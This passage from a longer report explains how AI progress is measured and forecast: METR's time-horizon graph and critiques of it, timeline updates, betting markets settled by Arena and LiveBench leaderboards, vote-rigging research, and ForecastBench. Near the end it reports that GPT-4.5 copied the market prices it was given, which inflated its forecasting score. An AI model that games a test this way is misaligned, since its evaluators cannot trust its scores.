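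Revisions to METR's graph can change forecasts that rely on it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to METR's version 1.1 and new measurements of models such as Opus 4.6.

By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how far growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling comes more easily than the last.

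Forecasts depend heavily on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. As a simplified example, suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, after ten doublings in 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first ten take only 26 months, and the horizon is infinite by month 40. Past measurements are little help in choosing between these assumptions, since Moss found that several growth curves fitted version 1.1 about equally well.

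Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

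In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates. This is only mildly reassuring, because each method supplies one input to the same model, so a mistake elsewhere in the model would affect all three dates. The authors still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

The forecast dates changed again on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

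The biggest single influence on this change was METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, not the time-horizon graph. In it, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

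The new dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

More seriously, outsiders can't check most of the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecast now depends less on the flawed but public graph and more on an estimate that readers have to take on trust.

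### Whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real work

In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. One of his complaints is that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program marks the work, the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it, and a single mistake seldom causes failure. METR listed these differences itself and scored its tasks for messiness. In its original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

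The models in that paper are long out of date, but the problem remains. In March 2026 METR reported that many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench would not be accepted into the projects they were meant to fix. OpenAI said in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America.

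Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that on 1 September the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

OpenAI's own comparison supports Naam on the direction of the gap, but these ratios are very uncertain estimates of its size. The 26.7 hours is Naam's conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. When he used the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to faulty tasks. METR's January note explains that if 2% of a test's tasks are broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero. By the same reasoning, if a fifth of the jobs employees assign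 are impossible or hopelessly vague, no model can have an 80% horizon above zero. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Witkin's harshest criticism is of how METR measured the human times that define its scale. The first version used 286 successful attempts on 97 of its tasks, about three per task, by engineers recruited mainly through METR staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, and Witkin argues that this rewarded slow work. The incentive is less clear than he suggests, because the fastest person on a task earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time taken. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get a $400 bonus for being fastest. If three people attempted it and each was equally likely to win, the chance of the bonus would be worth about $133 to each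 of them, more than the $100 from working an extra hour.

There is better evidence that METR's task times are long by an expert's standards. When METR tried tasks from its own codebase, the staff who maintained the code finished them 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. An employer deciding whether to replace an experienced engineer should therefore expect a model with a 12-hour horizon to handle work that would take that engineer much less than 12 hours.

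METR argued in its original paper that the trend would matter even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so it would delay a forecast by 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, or by 12 months if it is 3.6 months. That delay is acceptable to forecasters who only need the right decade, but too large for those debating 2027 or 2028.

Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, so METR may overstate the length of long tasks by more. Suppose horizons appear to grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If an expert really needs half an hour for the one-hour tasks and two hours for the 16-hour tasks, the horizon has doubled only twice, or once every eight months.

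This is a serious objection, but nobody has shown that the bias is that large. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time. The one bias it left untested, stronger people working on harder tasks, would make true growth faster than the graph shows, which is the opposite of the effect Witkin proposed. Witkin also predicted enormous confidence intervals for the human times. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals around models' horizons only modestly, although this does not cover a bias shared by the whole group of engineers.

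METR largely agrees with critics about jobs. On its main page, it says that the human times it uses are probably longer than an expert would need, that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and that horizons across economically valuable work probably vary by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives an older example of this variation from OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People typically needed about two minutes per task and completed 73% of them, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%, even though AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

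Such differences may last, because the models' poor judgement, described in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, probably comes from how companies train them. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A computer can supply one in moments for coding and mathematics, but a researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for months whether it was a good one.

Some forecasters now treat work that is easy to check separately from work that is not. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes very large software projects that agents completed with only moderately sophisticated harnesses, and limits its conclusion to work that is easy and cheap to check. METR's graph supports this narrower kind of forecast much more directly than it supports a forecast about jobs.

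### What newspapers and readers make of it

The graph reached people who don't read benchmark papers. Witkin quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". By February 2026 the graph had appeared in a Sky News story, which Coast FM republished as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

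The story said AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, although only the length of the tasks it could complete had doubled. It was more careful elsewhere. It explained the 50% success rate, noted that employment statistics showed little effect from AI, and quoted Joel Becker of METR saying the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements. It then overcorrected by suggesting that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". One uncertain result for Opus 4.6 could not show a speed-up, but version 1.1 had shown faster growth across many recent models.

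Some of the most alarming lines came from METR's own staff. Becker had stopped paying into a pension, and a colleague had told old friends to expect chaos far beyond anything in their lifetimes. These reflect opinions about where AI is heading that the graph cannot establish, though a reader could easily take them as findings.

METR's staff have also tried to restrain enthusiasm. In an MIT Technology Review article on the "most misunderstood" graph in AI, Sydney Von Arx of METR said that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson repeated the quotation and began his own list of myths. He concluded that AI was likely to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and less economically important than most enthusiasts predict. In November, MIT Technology Review again reported that readers often misinterpreted the original graph, and blamed the complexity of the measures.

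These are the mistakes that a newcomer is most likely to make:

| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| A model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours | A person would need 12 hours. Models usually finish much sooner. |
| AI fails half the time | It fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 95% success on five-minute tasks. |
| Each doubling makes AI twice as good | Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. |
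| An eight-hour horizon covers a day's work in any job | The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions, and the comparison is with a newcomer to the project. |
| The highest point is the most capable AI in existence | METR charts only public models, and misses some of those. |

Other people made claims that went well beyond what METR had measured. In spring 2025, Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* quoted a prediction circulating on Twitter that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. METR had not measured cognitive tasks in general, or the messiest ones.

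METR's wording has contributed to the confusion. Witkin objects to its phrase "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", which doesn't mention the agents' failures, the kind of task or whose completion time METR measured. He is right that a short summary should mention at least the 50% success rate.

These examples show that people misread the graph, but neither Witkin nor Sky News offers a survey or experiment to show how many do, or whether seeing the graph changes what people believe about AI. Researchers could test the effect on beliefs fairly easily by showing some readers the 50% graph and others the 80% version, then asking both groups how long a job they would trust an AI to finish. The two versions give 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, so a large difference in the answers would mean that the threshold affects readers' beliefs.

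### When the best models stay inside the companies

METR's graph includes only public models, so its trend depends on when companies release their best systems as well as how fast they build them. If companies kept stronger models for internal use, the trend could flatten while AI kept improving.

If every company waited three months between finishing a model and releasing it, the trend line would move three months to the right and the doubling time would stay the same. A growing delay would make the doubling time look longer. If the time horizons of internal models doubled every 3.6 months while the delay grew from two months to eight over a year, the public models released that year would reflect only six months of progress, and the graph would show a doubling every 7.2 months. A forecaster could mistake this for a return to the long-run rate.

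If the companies stopped releasing better models altogether, the public record could stay at 40 hours for a year while the internal one grew to about 400 hours. A large release at the end of that year would look like a sudden leap. Safety and business decisions would have caused both the plateau and the leap, while the pace of research stayed the same.

METR could show the effect of delays by also plotting each model at the date the company finished training it. Companies would have to disclose those dates, and the line would still leave out any model they never released.

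## Forecasting questions and betting markets settled by leaderboard scores

A leaderboard provides a public, dated number that a forecast can be checked against. Without one, nobody can settle whether a forecast such as "AI will be much better at coding by December" was right, because people can disagree about what "much better" means. A new estimate from METR allowed Cotra to admit within seven weeks that her forecast of METR's time horizons was too low.

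A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, the record on Epoch AI's index reached 174 points in 2026. Someone who had given an 80% chance that it would pass 170 that year would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who had given it 30% would have scored 0.49. Lower scores are better, and an average over many questions shows who forecasts well.

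On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 60%. To decide who gets paid, the exchange applies the contract's resolution criteria, which are written rules that name the source of the answer and the time to check it.

### The monthly "best AI model" markets

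Polymarket and Kalshi each run a monthly market on what will rank first on Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the results since August 2025. The volumes it lists over 15 months add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. The exchanges count volume differently. A contract that changes hands ten times is also counted ten times, so the money at risk was much less than these totals.

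| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $56,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | No listed model | $1.7 million |
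| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | No listed model | $97,000 |

Polymarket's contracts are on companies, while Kalshi's are on individual models. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so every contract became worthless. Buying contracts on all the listed Claude models was therefore not the same as betting on Anthropic.

Kalshi's market on LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite the questions, also doesn't cover every possible winner. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the market pays out on which company leads the coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December. In August, the fifth-place model came from Abacus.AI, which had no contract. If a company without a contract wins, all nine contracts pay nothing.

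Claude Fable 5 led that table by about two points in August, and traders priced Anthropic at almost 60 cents, implying a chance of almost 60%. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%, and put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. With four months left, the panel expected new models to matter more than a two-point lead. The December result alone can't show whether the traders' or the panel's estimate was better.

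These markets are useful for predicting which company will be ahead, but they provide much less information about the speed of progress. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 won every Kalshi market from February to June, which could have happened whether its rivals were improving quickly or hardly at all.

### What counts as first place

According to DeFi Rate, both exchanges use the December text ranking without style control, which is Arena's correction for length and formatting. In November 2025 Polymarket ran two markets, one without the correction (Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* reproduces the rule) and one with it (Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?*), so different companies could have won them.

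Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a model that takes the lead at 11 would win only on Polymarket. Kalshi uses the column called Rank (UB), for upper bound. Arena calculates this rank by counting the models that are ahead by more than the margin of error, then adding one. The model with the highest score therefore always ranks first, tied with any model it doesn't lead by more than that margin. Kalshi breaks these ties by score, so in practice the model with the highest score wins.

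An older contract, Kalshi's *TOPAI*, used the same column but did not pay if two models tied. A company needed a statistically clear lead at one of the daily checks, which is far harder than having the highest score. Two people who made the same correct prediction about Arena's scores could have received different payouts because their contracts had different rules.

Polymarket has changed its wording too. In April 2026 it used the Score column and broke ties by the alphabetical order of the models' names, according to Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17*. By May, according to Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?*, it used the Rank column first and then the score. The December rule adds that unrounded scores count, and keeps alphabetical order as a last resort.

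If two equally good models' scores differ only by chance, and the difference has a standard error of 5 points, the scores will round to the same whole number about 8% of the time. Under an alphabetical rule, Anthropic would win all those ties against Google or OpenAI. By contrast, Polymarket Explorer's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena leaderboard debut* settles on the displayed score alone, so 1,509.6 would pass a threshold of 1,510 if Arena displayed it as 1,510. That market settles the day after a model appears, when luck in private testing distorts its score most.

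If Arena closed permanently, markets based on its leaderboard would resolve in different ways. DeFi Rate reports that Polymarket's December market would resolve to "Other". Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* would use another source, which its rule does not name. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve to "No". Polymarket Explorer's *Next Google Gemini Model* would also resolve to "No", but only after the score had been unavailable for seven days.

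### Inside information and rigged votes

Some people know the answer to these questions early. Arena's staff can see the private scores of unreleased models, and developers know their own release dates. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* reproduces the rules for one Arena market, which prohibit trading by employees of the source agency and anyone with important non-public information. Such a ban is hard to enforce against someone who trades under a false name or passes the information to a friend.

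The documented cases of suspected insider trading concern other AI and technology markets. In December 2025, The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts had made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before the deadline. The trades raised suspicion but did not prove that the account holders had inside information. US authorities have charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make over $1 million on Polymarket, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Those bets were on what people searched for on Google. In September, the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

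Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it can make prices more accurate. Rigging the votes would damage the leaderboard for everyone who uses it, including people who have never placed a bet. Theorists have long known that markets are less reliable when traders can affect the result. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models this problem as a game in which players' later actions work like votes.

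A small number of votes can shift a model's rating. Suppose a model has won half of 5,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Another 150 wins would raise its share to 51.5% and its rating by 10 points. The difficulty for an attacker is being shown the target model often enough. If Arena drew evenly from 427 models, the target would appear in about one battle in 214, and the attacker would need some 32,000 battles to vote for it 150 times.

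*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) shows that votes between other models can also move a target model up or down, because Arena calculates all the ratings together. In experiments with about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would take roughly a thousand votes on a simulated Arena without bot protection. According to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, that research team then worked with Arena on defences such as logins and limits on how fast people can vote. Neither paper shows that an attack would succeed against the current site, or that anyone has rigged Arena for a bet.

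Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its account of the incentive is sound. If a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if it wins, $10,000 buys 50,000 of them. Raising the chance of winning from 20% to 70% makes them worth $35,000 on average, a gain of $25,000 before the cost of the fake votes. In a market with little trading, buying that many contracts would push up the price and shrink the profit. The incentive is strongest when a lot of money is bet on a close race.

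A betting market can pay out on a ranking that is later corrected. In June 2026 a song reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart, and Kalshi paid traders who had bet on it at long odds. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial and moved the song to fourth place. Nobody has publicly proved that the streams were connected to the bets. The same problem could affect bets on AI leaderboards. Arena regularly removes suspicious votes, and under Kalshi's rules for both Arena and LiveBench, revisions made after the deadline don't count.

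### The Manifold market on Epoch's index

A question about a score can be more informative than one about first place. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* matches a question in the 2026 forecasting survey by AI Digest. Manifold uses play money. The market divides the possible scores into ranges, mostly five points wide, and a score exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher range. In March 2026, traders gave these odds:

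| Highest score | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | 5.8% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% |
| 180 or more | 14% |

The market resolves to the highest score Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. If Epoch changes its method, its scale or the set of benchmarks, the official scores at the end of the year still count. But if the scores "change their meaning", the person resolving the market may adjust them to make them comparable with the old ones or declare the result ambiguous.

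The second provision is necessary because Epoch could shift the whole scale. If it moved every score down by 50 points, the November record of 174 would become 124, and under a purely literal rule, all bets on a score below 155 would pay out. An adjustment would restore the 174. Smaller changes are harder to judge. Epoch's decision in March to use each model's best result across all settings probably raised some scores slightly, and 174 is only one point below the next range. It is unclear from the rule whether such a change alters the meaning of the scores.

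Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, makes the final decision. He can also choose to count a model that came out in 2026 but got its score later. For example, a model released just before Christmas might not have enough benchmark results for a score by New Year's Eve.

Other conditions seem to have come from a template for single benchmarks. Under one of them, an AI system may not spend more on computing than a person would be paid for the same work. Suppose a test has ten questions and the AI solves six. Its budget is what people would be paid to answer the six cheapest questions, say $300, plus the highest of those six payments, say $100, for each of the four questions it failed, or $700 in total. OpenAI's o3 would have failed this condition on ARC-AGI in 2024, when its best run cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as a person.

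Applying the condition strictly is hardly practical, because Lifland would have to estimate human and computing costs for all 37 benchmarks behind the index and then recalculate it without any result that was too expensive. Someone betting on this question is therefore mostly betting on the number on Epoch's website, with a small chance that Lifland changes it.

### What a rule has to fix in advance

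The disputes and near-misses suggest what a sound question needs:

| What the rule should fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The version of the test | Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which changed which answers counted as right. |
| The harness and settings | GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 100% with the other. |
| The date, hour and time zone | Kalshi and Polymarket can pay different winners because they check two hours apart. |
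| Which models count | Every listed contract can lose, as in three of Kalshi's monthly markets. |
| Ties and rounding | The alphabet decides, or 1,509.6 counts as 1,510 in one market but not in another. |
| Later corrections | An exchange pays out on a result that the source withdraws a few days later. |
| What happens if the leaderboard closes | The question has no source. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025. |

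A forecasting question about ARC-AGI-3 could be whether any public model will have a displayed score of at least 90.0% on the Verified Leaderboard, with the standard harness, at noon Eastern Time on 31 March 2027. The question would need to specify the standard harness because the answer would otherwise already be yes. The exchange would use the scoring formula in force when the question opened. It would wait two weeks before paying and accept any corrections made in that time. If the leaderboard had closed, the exchange would use the last archived copy from before the deadline.

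Waiting two weeks to settle a market makes it harder to profit from fake votes or a mistaken score, but it delays traders' payouts. Castle recommends such delays, along with limits on the size of a market. Discretion like Lifland's is more useful when a test may change in ways nobody can list beforehand. It suits a play-money question about AI progress better than a market with millions of dollars in it, where the losing side would have a strong reason to contest the decision.

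### How well people have forecast benchmark scores

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a large set of AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Between 25 and 100 people had forecast each question, and the most accurate forecasters won prize money.

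Forecasters gave a range of possible values, with probabilities attached. To look for bias, Prieto calculated how much probability the crowd had placed below the true answer. If people had given a 90% chance that a score would be lower than it turned out to be, the result was 0.9. For an unbiased crowd, these results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across all 69 questions they were consistent with that, but the separate categories were not:

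| What people forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' value | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

People underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress. One explanation is that AI improves unusually fast on well-defined tests and its wider effects come later. Prieto warns that some of the other measures were poor indicators of AI progress. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months can depend on conference deadlines.

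The forecasts were not very accurate either. About 70% did better than spreading the probability evenly over the range. Their average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. An even spread scores 0, and higher is better. Forecasts up to about two years ahead were no less accurate than shorter-term ones. When forecasters were too optimistic, the true value often fell below the range to which they had given 90% of the probability.

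Earlier evidence is mixed. Prieto found no bias in the 34 resolved questions of a smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020. A 2021 analysis of 64 questions had found weak signs that people expected AI to progress faster than it did. Most of the tournament's questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the results may not describe how people forecast now.

Recent predictions about scores have mostly been too low:

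| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' trend line for Epoch's index in November 2026 | 167 | 174 |
| Manifold traders in March, for the highest index score of 2026 | About 172 (median) | 174 by November |
| Cotra in January, for METR's record horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (median) | About 40 hours by September |
| Epoch AI in 2025, for the hardest FrontierMath Tier 4 problems | Possibly decades | 14 months |

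The Manifold traders did best, with an error that was small compared with the width of the ranges, but they had at least two more months of information than the others. These four cases are not a random sample, and all of them cover a period when AI progressed faster than its long-run trend, so they should count as closer to one surprise than four. They fit the pattern in the Metaculus tournament, but a forecaster who added a fixed amount to every prediction would be relying on a bias that seems to apply to benchmarks and might not last.

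### ForecastBench, a leaderboard for forecasting

AI models also make forecasts, and ForecastBench ranks them by accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series such as share prices and counts of riots, and half from forecasting sites such as Manifold and Polymarket. Nobody knows the answers yet, so models cannot have memorised them. The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

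In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The median forecast by members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. If that trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

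The institute also projected that models would match superforecasters on the data series half of the test in June 2026 and on the market half in March 2026. Both dates are earlier than the one for the two halves combined, probably because o3 led on the data and GPT-4.5 led on the markets, while a model must be good at both to get a high combined score.

GPT-4.5's lead on the market questions had another cause: the institute gave models the current market price in one version of the test, and some copied it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched exactly. A model that copies prices can look almost as accurate as the market without any knowledge of the question. Once several models do this, newer ones have little room to improve, which helps explain why a model from February 2025 was still ahead. Models'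 scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 points a year without the prices, compared with 0.015 with them.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the copying to argue against claims that AI has caught up. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their staying ahead, but the institute had reported the problem itself. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up live prices as well. That would be harder to detect than copying the prices the institute supplies. It would also be more effective, because the supplied prices are usually about ten days old by the deadline.

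Superforecasters still held first place overall on 13 April 2026. On market questions they scored 80.3 on the institute's new Brier Index, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 to someone who always answers 50% and 100 to someone who is always certain and right. The two scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the gap was still large seven months before the projected date. The original interval extends 14 months past November, so models could miss that date and still catch up within the interval.

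Headlines about AI matching superforecasters relied on a preliminary board that includes only the data-series questions, which make up half the test. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on that board in March, but only one was still above it in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment treats this as noise, which is plausible with so few results. A reader who saw only the March headline would have wrongly concluded that the models led on the whole test.

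The human score is also old. Superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, under time pressure and without working in teams. Current models answer different questions, and the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare the two groups. GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison depends on other models that link the two sets of questions.

Metaculus avoids that problem in its own series, FutureEval, by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer about 100 of the same questions in each tournament. A team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems in each of the first four tournaments, which ran from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals' lead tends to be larger on numerical and multiple-choice questions, which ForecastBench does not ask.
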